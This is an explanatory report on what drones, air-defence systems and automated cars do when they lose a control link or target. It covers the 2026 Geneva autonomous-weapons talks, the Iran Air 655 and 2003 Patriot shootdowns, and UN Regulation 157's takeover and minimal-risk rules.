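Some makers also advertise a way to call off an attack already under way. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, calls this a "wave-off", and Israel Aerospace Industries describes an abort function for its Harop. Like the abort function in the American safety guide, these need a working link, so they cannot help when the link is lost. The companies' descriptions do not come with independent test results, so they do not show how often the function works in time.

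Some guided weapons have no control link to lose, because no operator takes part after launch. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a US Army missile designed to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of targets that people had selected. Each munition could then search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. Because the operators had chosen the whole group, a munition could have switched from one tank to another within it without error, but leaving the group would have been an error, and nobody could have called the munition back.

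### What the argument from jamming supports

Armed forces have reason to want drones that continue after link loss, because an enemy with a jammer can defeat a drone that aborts whenever its link fails, without shooting it down. The abort rule would also soon become known, since the enemy would see drones turning away.

This argument is sound for link loss. Jamming the radio does not change which truck the operator chose, and a drone that was following the right truck a second earlier is probably still following it. The argument is much weaker for target loss. Suppose, for illustration, that jamming cuts the links of 60 drones late in their attacks. Of these, 47 keep following the right truck, 10 detect that they have lost it, and 3 switch to tracking another truck without any warning.

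| Rule after link loss | Attacks on the right truck | Attacks on a wrong truck | Attacks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Continue unless the software registers target loss | 47 | 3 | 10 |
| Continue towards the best match in every case | 47, plus some of the 10 | 3, plus the rest of the 10 | 0 |

The military complaint is about the 47 attacks that an "always abort" rule prevents. A force can carry out all of them and still abort in the 10 doubtful cases. Anyone who wants the drone to attack in those cases too needs another argument, such as that every vehicle in the area is hostile.

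Under the middle rule, 3 of the 50 completed attacks, or 6 percent, hit a truck that nobody selected, because the switch of target went unnoticed. Aborting on link loss would prevent these 3 attacks, but it would also prevent every correct attack after the link is lost. Whether the errors are tolerable depends on what else drives on the road and on the real error rate, for which public figures are lacking. A working link would not have prevented all three either, since an operator can also miss a switch.

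### What can change after the last human look

Humanitarian critics of these weapons object that the situation can change between when a person last sees the target and when the weapon explodes. A bus may pull up beside a targeted truck, the truck may stop outside a clinic, or its crew may climb out and surrender. The drone can be following the right truck in all three cases, so better tracking would not resolve the objection. The objection also applies when a drone loses its control link but keeps track of its target.

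The objection is legal as well as moral. Under the law of armed conflict, as A News summarises it, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many but not all states have joined, also obliges them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that civilian harm would be excessive. This duty still applies after the link is lost, but the operator can no longer see through the drone's camera whether the attack should be stopped, or command the drone to stop it.

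Defenders of these drones can reply that artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell. The comparison works when the operator last saw the target shortly before impact. A truck at 60 km/h travels 50 m in three seconds, usually along road the operator has already seen, but it travels 10 km in ten minutes. A shell also lands near the place the gunner assessed, whereas a drone follows the truck and may explode in a village its operator never looked at. The objection therefore gets stronger with the time and distance since the last look. This supports limiting both, but it does not show that a drone must abort the instant its link drops.

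The kind of target also matters. In its working paper for the Geneva talks, ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, and that will not change in the minutes after the link is lost. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition is a military target only because of its use, which ends when the crew unload it. The restriction would remove some of the ways a target can stop being lawful after link loss, but it would not protect a bus beside the tank.

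### Whether choosing the target settles the matter

Diplomats in Geneva argued over nearly the same point in September 2026, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and paragraph 25 of its text described which weapons count. It excluded a weapon if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A drone that continues towards a designated truck would seem to be excluded.

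The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records that on 1 September some delegations wanted a further condition. Norway understood the exclusion to cover a vehicle with a particular number plate, or a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. It supported Brazil's point that people should determine the circumstances of the engagement as well as choose the target. Israel objected to a proposed reference to the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question was who determines the target, and that once personnel have done so they have already made the critical judgement.

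Singapore replied that a state can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but can never determine them exactly, because it cannot control the weather or the enemy's actions. It proposed that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account. China pointed out that operators of passively triggered weapons, which date from the First World War, cannot know the moment of engagement in advance, so a strict condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

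Israel's position is the jamming argument in legal terms, and Norway's is close to the argument from a changing scene. Both positions depend on the weapon staying with the target that people chose. If the track has moved to another truck, the drone is no longer attacking the target that the personnel determined.

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair put on record the understanding that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. Under that understanding, a "specific group" is one that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and a system that picks its targets from within a class counts as autonomous. A drone that can choose a new truck after losing its target therefore appears to count, at least when it uses that ability. An identity switch, in which the drone's track drifts to another object by mistake,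 is a less clear case. The official definitions quoted by Sari (2026) in a legal paper on target selection depend on the word "select", and it is not obvious that a drone selects anything when this happens.

Existing law does not resolve this either. It prohibits attacks that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets is specific enough. If it is, switching from one enemy truck to another might not breach this rule, even though the operator chose only one of them. Switching to a farmer's truck is an attack on a civilian object under either interpretation, and whether anyone is legally to blame depends on what they knew and which precautions they took.

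### Deactivation, time and area in the draft text

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the wording closest to a rule on fallback behaviour. Under this draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both. A state may therefore rely on an automatic mechanism alone, which needs no control link, or on an operator's order alone, even though the order cannot reach a weapon that has lost its link. The draft does not specify what should trigger the mechanism, mentions neither link loss nor target loss, and gives no figure for "timely".

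Under the same draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, and should confine it to a defined perimeter. Like the expiring authorisation in the American safety guide, these limits apply even if nobody has noticed an error. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and must end its attack within two minutes of the last human designation can follow a mistaken track for a little over 3 km at most. With a limit of thirty minutes, it can follow one for 50 km. However, the draft does not require the time limit to start when a person last confirmed the target.

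The draft separately prohibits weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. A commander would have trouble meeting that test without knowing whether a drone that loses its target will circle, crash or pick another truck.

The December wording was revised before the final text was agreed. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists a further version from June and a revised draft report from 3 September, and the final text differs again. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the final text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. By its account, the final text lacks earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. Another United Nations transcript records that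 the chair had at one stage asked for both a weapon's operation and its effects to be predictable.

Those deletions matter for lost links and lost targets because engineers decide what a drone does in either event long before launch. Without design, the text covers only the people who use the drone after that decision has been made. Predictability was also the closest the text came to requiring anyone to know the fallback in advance. The final report keeps the requirement for human control and judgement, but Türkiye put on record that it does not read this as constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A drone that continues after losing its link is compatible with that reading.

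### Where the talks stand after November 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the report to serve as the basis for treaty negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. If that view prevails, each state will also decide what its drones do after losing a link or a target.

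The review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the mandate. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

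Instead, the parties gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Until the group reports in 2028, the general law of armed conflict and each country's own rules continue to apply to drones that lose their control link or target.

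## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootings of 2003

A person can decide on an attack without knowing what the weapon will hit, though the diplomats in Geneva mostly assumed otherwise. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was a fighter. People were also in charge of the American Patriot batteries that destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery is a radar and a set of launchers on the ground that fire at aircraft and incoming missiles.

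### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and weapons control system that can track many aircraft at once but cannot tell what type they are. Its computers recorded the radar's measurements and, for most of the operators, which tracks they called up. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used those recordings in the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings, with comments by two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

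The ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The table follows Fogarty's timeline, with times in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | The airliner, from the ship's recordings | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, just airborne | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
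| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots | An operator reports a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft, about 350 knots | The captain announces that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft, 360 knots | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Crew members report a descent, and the captain decides to fire |
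| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft, 385 knots | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 13,500 ft |

The middle column describes an ordinary airliner climbing to its assigned height of 14,000 ft. The ship's crew linked the airliner's track to information that belonged to something else. They certainly did this with the identification signal and may also have done it with the track number. The radar followed the airliner without a break, so the error was not an identity switch in the tracking software.

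### A signal from the airfield

Military forces identify aircraft with a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A ship or battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. IFF has several modes, including Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit.

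About three minutes after take-off, the operator responsible for identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The Aegis computer never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner. The operator had seen the reply on a separate indicator, which displayed replies from whatever distance he had selected.

When he selected the airliner's track, he set this distance to cover Bandar Abbas, where the aircraft had just taken off. The setting did not move with the track, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so the indicator still showed replies from the airfield. The air over the Gulf that morning formed a duct that carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Fogarty thought such an aircraft was the likely source. Crist called this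 plausible but noted that nobody could verify it. The reply appeared only briefly, and the crew did not see it again on the ship's main system.

Crowe did not consider the mistake critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The rules may have required that, but the label changed how people handled later evidence. Fogarty concluded that after the Mode II report, the officer who relayed tracking information was convinced he was watching an F-14 and unconsciously distorted what he passed on to fit that belief.

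### The number that moved to another aircraft

Ships in a group share their radar tracks over a data link, and each track has a number so that people can refer to the same aircraft. If two ships report the same aircraft, it can have two numbers for a while. Once the computers match the two tracks, they keep one number, and the other becomes available for a different aircraft.

Flight 655 had two track numbers. According to the US Department of Defense timeline, the Vincennes first reported it over the link as track 4474, and several operators selected it under that number. Within about a minute, others were following it as 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to a different aircraft, 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 11,900 ft and 448 knots. Forty seconds later, the number disappeared from the ship's system.

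In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), then director of the US Navy's history command, writes that 4131 was the number given to the airliner by USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Aegis recognised that both ships were tracking the same aircraft and kept the frigate's number instead of the Vincennes's own, 4474. The computer then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Captain Will Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his crew correctly replied that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet, not the airliner.

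Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on the data link, because two aircraft never carried the number 4131 at the same time. This does not rule out Cox's account, in which the airliner kept 4131 and the captain used its old number, but Fogarty explained the reports of a descent differently. He blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to see what one already expects. He also suggested that an officer might have read out the falling distance and others taken it for altitude. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 ft, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

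The track-number explanation came from Rogers himself. In her 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and found support for it. She concluded that the failure to distinguish between two aircraft mattered more than stress. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the same school, calls the mixed-up numbers "one possible explanation", while Cox presents them as settled fact.

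The recorded speeds support the explanation that the crew read another aircraft's data. Some crew members remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots. In the timeline, the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, while the other aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Confusing distance with altitude would not explain the error in speed.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Track 4474 had left the ship's system by about 06:53:45 at the latest, and Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to the captain were correct until about then. Some of the crew remembered an earlier descent, when the airliner was 20 to 25 miles away, which would fit. The reused number may therefore have started the belief in a descent, but it does not easily explain why an officer kept reporting one until launch.

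If Cox is right, the simple precaution of keeping a discarded track number out of use for several minutes would have exposed the error, because the computer could then have responded to the captain's question with "no such track".

### Whether the captain could have refused

Rogers could hold his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and he did so because his crew had detected none of the radar emissions they would expect from a fighter. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, so waiting until it was 10 miles away gained him more than a minute and a half.

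How much longer he could have waited depends on which weapons an F-14 might have carried. American intelligence had told the ship that an F-14 would need to come within two miles to drop bombs. At 385 knots, flying from 10 miles to two takes 75 seconds. Subtracting about 20 seconds for the ship's missiles to reach the aircraft leaves a little under a minute. Iran also had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and if an F-14 had carried those, he had no time left to wait. Cox notes that no intelligence showed Iranian F-14s carrying air-to-surface missiles, although analysts thought it possible.

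If the threat had been real, not firing could therefore have left the ship badly damaged. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and the Navy had then told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers was also responsible for a second American ship nearby.

A useful check would have taken much less than a minute. The captain's air-defence adviser had a display in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing. Crist criticised him for passing on the report of a descent without looking at the display, and thought this last report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 ft and nine miles away could still attack. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

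Crowe's argument makes it very hard for the crew of an innocent aircraft to show that they are not a threat. He also discounted the civilian code and air route, because an attacker could use both. The remaining options were to answer the ship's radio warnings or turn away. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings were also addressed to an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", so even a pilot who heard them might not have realised they were meant for him.

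In confirm mode, as described for the drone, the system asks the operator. Here the crew asked the target instead and counted its silence against it, so the default when no reply came in time was to shoot.

### Five chances to catch the mistake

Several people were in a position to correct the identification:

- An officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.
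- A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. Cox attributes this to the dark room, the difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure.
- The task force commander agreed to the engagement and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live data with which to check the identification.
- Two men on the Sides decided that it was a flight carrying pilgrims. They said that they told the officer in charge of their ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.
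- The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat. According to Cox, he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture and did not transmit his view.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson thought that track 4131 "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". The commander who gave permission relied instead on the label that the Vincennes had sent him.

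A second opinion adds protection only if the second person can detect the first person's mistake. Suppose three people each catch a false identification four times out of five. If they examine the evidence separately, all three miss it once in 125 cases. If the second and third hear only the first person's conclusion, the error goes undetected once in five cases, however many people approve it.

The crew had reasons to accept what they heard. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and in April Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle at sea. The Vincennes had not been in combat before that morning. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The internal voice circuits were overloaded. The large screens in front of the captain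 showed course and speed but could not show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare successive figures on a small text display. The captain was watching the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

Crowe argued that nobody can double-check every report in those conditions, and Fogarty found no negligence. Cox is more critical of how the ship came to be there. The Vincennes had followed the speedboats into Iranian territorial waters, and some Navy officers believed that Rogers had created his own emergency by being too aggressive.

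### A Tornado classified as a missile

A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Both men on board died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The battery's computer classified objects partly by how they flew and partly by whether they replied to an IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they drew on many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria when it began its descent. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

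Two identification channels had failed. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, but the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely caused by a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could not follow the procedure for a failed transponder without knowing that it had failed. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is not encrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes could have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any interrogation during the mission.

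When the Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating autonomously, it means that the battery was largely on its own. The crew decided to launch. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

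The crew could have held fire, and the board said in hindsight that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have let it destroy their radar and kill them, leaving the troops they were protecting exposed to ballistic missiles. The displays in their shelter gave the crew no good way to tell the two situations apart.

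Training also pushed Patriot crews towards firing, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Register (2004), reporting on a British minister's account of the loss, quotes a reference to "inexperienced US troops", but the board described the crew as fully trained and instead criticised their training, which had covered generic threats and not the particular weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm.

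### The F/A-18 ten days later

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing him. Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both shootings, but its full report is classified. According to the public summary, Patriot classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The summary's account of the shootings does not identify either aircraft, but the Tornado was taken for an anti-radiation missile, so White's F/A-18 must have been taken for a ballistic missile. The summary also lists a briefing on an F/A-18 friendly-fire incident, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* links the review to White's death.

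| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Patriot's role against that class | Self-defence | Its main assigned task |
| Identification | No Mode 4 reply, and Mode 1 codes not loaded | No details published for this aircraft |
| Operating mode | Battery largely cut off, with the crew launching | Not published for this battery |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Not published |

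The published findings do not cover what the Army changed between the two shootings. The British board wanted tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but those would not have protected the aircraft that the software mistook for a ballistic missile.

Refusing to fire would also have had different consequences in the second case, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery itself, while a ballistic missile threatens whatever the battery is defending. Commanders in 2003 were worried about chemical warheads and wanted to intercept at high altitude, which left less time to wait.

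The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's general operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that operators had been trained to trust the software. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but over 30 days of the war in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With numbers like these, even a very reliable classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for one on a fraction f of sorties. The share of its alarms that are real is then

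9 / (9 + 41,000f).

About 69 percent of the alarms are real if the error occurs once in 10,000 sorties, but only 18 percent are if it occurs once in 1,000. The true rate is not public, and several batteries might detect the same aircraft, which would add chances for error. An operator who has learned to trust the software will approve the false alarms along with the real ones. Laboratory experiments have also examined this habit.

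The nine missile engagements are also the best argument for the design. The Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone in the coalition. A rule that made crews hold fire whenever they had some doubt might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through.

### Changes after the shootings

The Navy's changes after 1988 concentrated on displays and operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would give Aegis operators psychological tests and modify the devices that show critical information about approaching targets. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. He also wanted the Navy to find a way to make the identification indicator follow the selected track, which would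 remove the cause of the Mode II mistake. He found no fault with the track numbers, and his published recommendations do not mention their reuse.

Fogarty proposed that ships include an aircraft's transponder code and position in their warnings, so that the pilot could recognise his own flight. Crist rejected this inexpensive change because he considered the existing wording adequate.

The British measures of 2004 addressed the silent failure in the Tornado. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. The Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out these and the board's other recommendations. The inquiry had taken a year, partly because investigators struggled to get American technical data in a usable format, according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the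 British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the exchange of data between air-defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. According to SpaceNews's summary, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy.

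Giving operators more control would help only if they also had better information. The crew of the Vincennes overruled a computer that had the right altitude. In Kuwait the operators had little information that could have shown them the computer was wrong. The Board's proposals for better data links therefore matter at least as much as its call for more human control.

It also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed if the crew on the ground or at sea can see the corridor and take it into account. Flight 655 was inside a civilian air route 20 miles wide. The air-defence adviser's screen on the Vincennes showed that route as a single line, and the captain treated the airliner's distance of about three miles from the centre as a sign that it was hostile.

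## Driving rules that ask the driver first and then stop the car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car that is driving itself on a motorway to stop if its driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The regulation sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches. The driver can do something else during that time, but must stay belted in the seat and be able to take over.

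The systems may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. *UN R157*, an amendment history on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, dates the regulation's first version to January 2021, with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while stopping for an unresponsive driver.

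### From the transition demand to a standstill

When the system detects that it cannot go on driving, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If it knows about the event in advance, as with the motorway exit on its route, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the event. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

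| Time since the demand began | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, turns off films and other distractions on the car's screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
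| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² |
| After the car has stopped | Switches itself off and leaves the car where it is until the driver acts |

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m during the ten-second wait and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It stops after about 19 seconds and 520 m, so a demand for a known exit has to begin at least that far ahead, unless the car slows during the wait.

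These values come from the 2023 text, and later amendments seem not to have changed them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes an adopted change that restricts some lane changes and revises the wording about engine restarts. The summary mentions no new times.

This is confirm mode, with a timeout treated as a refusal. After the manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next time the engine starts. SAE J3016 gives no figure for the wait. Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds, but the clause that sets it gives no maximum. A later section covers experiments on whether drivers can take over safely in that time.

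The wait makes sense because stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous. While the system can still drive, driving for ten more seconds adds little risk and may avoid the stop. If the system suffers a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the regulation allows it to start the manoeuvre at once.

The regulation also deals with a weakness of confirm mode that the drone example exposed, where an owner taps "yes" without looking. Simply taking hold of the steering wheel ends the transition demand only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because the driver is looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. (The driver can also take over by other means, such as steering firmly enough to override the system.)

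The system must also check in advance that the driver could respond to a transition demand. It issues one if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must have found at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after showing both signs could therefore sleep for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, or longer if the manufacturer has set the final wait above 10 seconds. The car drives normally during that time, so the delay matters only if something else goes wrong.

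### Why an emergency manoeuvre does not wait

Under the United Nations text, a collision risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre without first asking the driver, because the collision is seconds away. It must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is appropriate.

For a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop when it brakes at a. Dividing by v shows how far away the collision is, in seconds at the current speed, when the risk becomes imminent:

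t = v / (2a), with a = 5 m/s².

This gives 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. At either speed, a car that issued a transition demand at that moment and kept driving would hit the obstacle before the four-second deadline for escalating the warning.

Another rule gives a time budget for a vehicle that cuts in and becomes the new lead vehicle. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the intruding wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, exceeds

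v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. In effect, the car has 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If it is going 36 km/h faster than the other vehicle, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 m. The rule also requires that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and that it keeps its speed. If the gap is shorter, the regulation accepts that the car may not be able to avoid the collision, but the system must not switch itself off.

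After an emergency manoeuvre, the system keeps operating and may drive off again, because the problem was on the road and has gone. The system stays off after a minimal risk manoeuvre, because either it had a problem or the driver did not respond.

Acting without a human answer is much easier to defend in a car than in a Patriot battery. A false alarm causes hard braking, which can lead to a rear-end collision but is usually harmless. The system also only needs to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it or determining whether it is the vehicle the car was following a moment ago.

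### Minimal risk and safe states

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the procedure that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The 2022 version of *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the automated driving vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, described this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision. In its examples, the right manoeuvre depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull over to the hard shoulder and stop gently, whereas a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, might have to stop immediately.

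ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on the safety of automated driving, distinguishes the minimal risk condition from a safe state. Some standards treat this condition as an automated car's safe state, following a long habit in engineering, since many machines are safe when switched off and standing still. A good argument for separating the terms is that "minimal" is relative to the available options, while a safe state has to meet a fixed requirement, the absence of unreasonable risk. Regulation No. 157 calls for a stopping place with the greatest reduction in risk "achievable under the given circumstances". If a car loses its steering just past a blind bend at night, that place may be the lane it is in, where a lorry could hit it half a minute later, so the car can reach its minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

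A car can also be in a safe state without having reached a minimal risk condition. For example, a car that loses one of its sensors and drives on at reduced speed may pose no unreasonable risk. Treating the two as the same could lead designers to stop cars that would be safer moving, or to count a stop in an unsafe place as a success.

### A lost or switched lead vehicle

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to measure the distance to the next vehicle in front and keep a safe gap. The target is whatever vehicle is ahead in the lane, so if the lead vehicle takes an exit and another takes its place, the system has not lost its target. For the drone and the weapon in earlier sections, a person had designated one object, and any other was the wrong target.

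A wrong match can still cause a crash if the car's software measures its gap to a vehicle that is not in front of it. For example, a car is following a van at 60 km/h when its track jumps to a lorry in the next lane, just as the van brakes. The minimum gap for a car at that speed is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. At that gap, if both vehicles brake equally hard, the car avoids the van only if it starts braking within 1.6 seconds of the van doing so. An error that hides the braking van for two seconds uses up all of that time, and the software may not have recovered by then.

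Whether the car fails to brake depends on its design. If the detector still reports the van as a separate object, software that brakes for anything in the car's lane will stop for the van, whatever track number it has. The danger is greater if the software stores only one lead vehicle and ignores everything else, or if it merges the van and the lorry into one track.

Two standards cover different causes of such errors. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although every part works as designed. These can come from gaps in the specification or from the limits of sensors and algorithms. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A limit may stay harmless for years until something on the road, known in ISO 21448 as a triggering condition, exposes it.

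| Cause | What the software does | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's processor crashes | Loses the van | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun blinds a working camera | Loses the van | ISO 21448 |
| Corrupted memory swaps two track numbers | Follows the lorry in the next lane | ISO 26262 |
| The matching step picks the lorry on a bend | Follows the lorry in the next lane | ISO 21448 |

The two ways of losing the van look the same to the driver, and so do the two ways of switching to the lorry. A programming mistake falls under ISO 26262 if the code departs from its specification, and under ISO 21448 if the code meets an inadequate specification.

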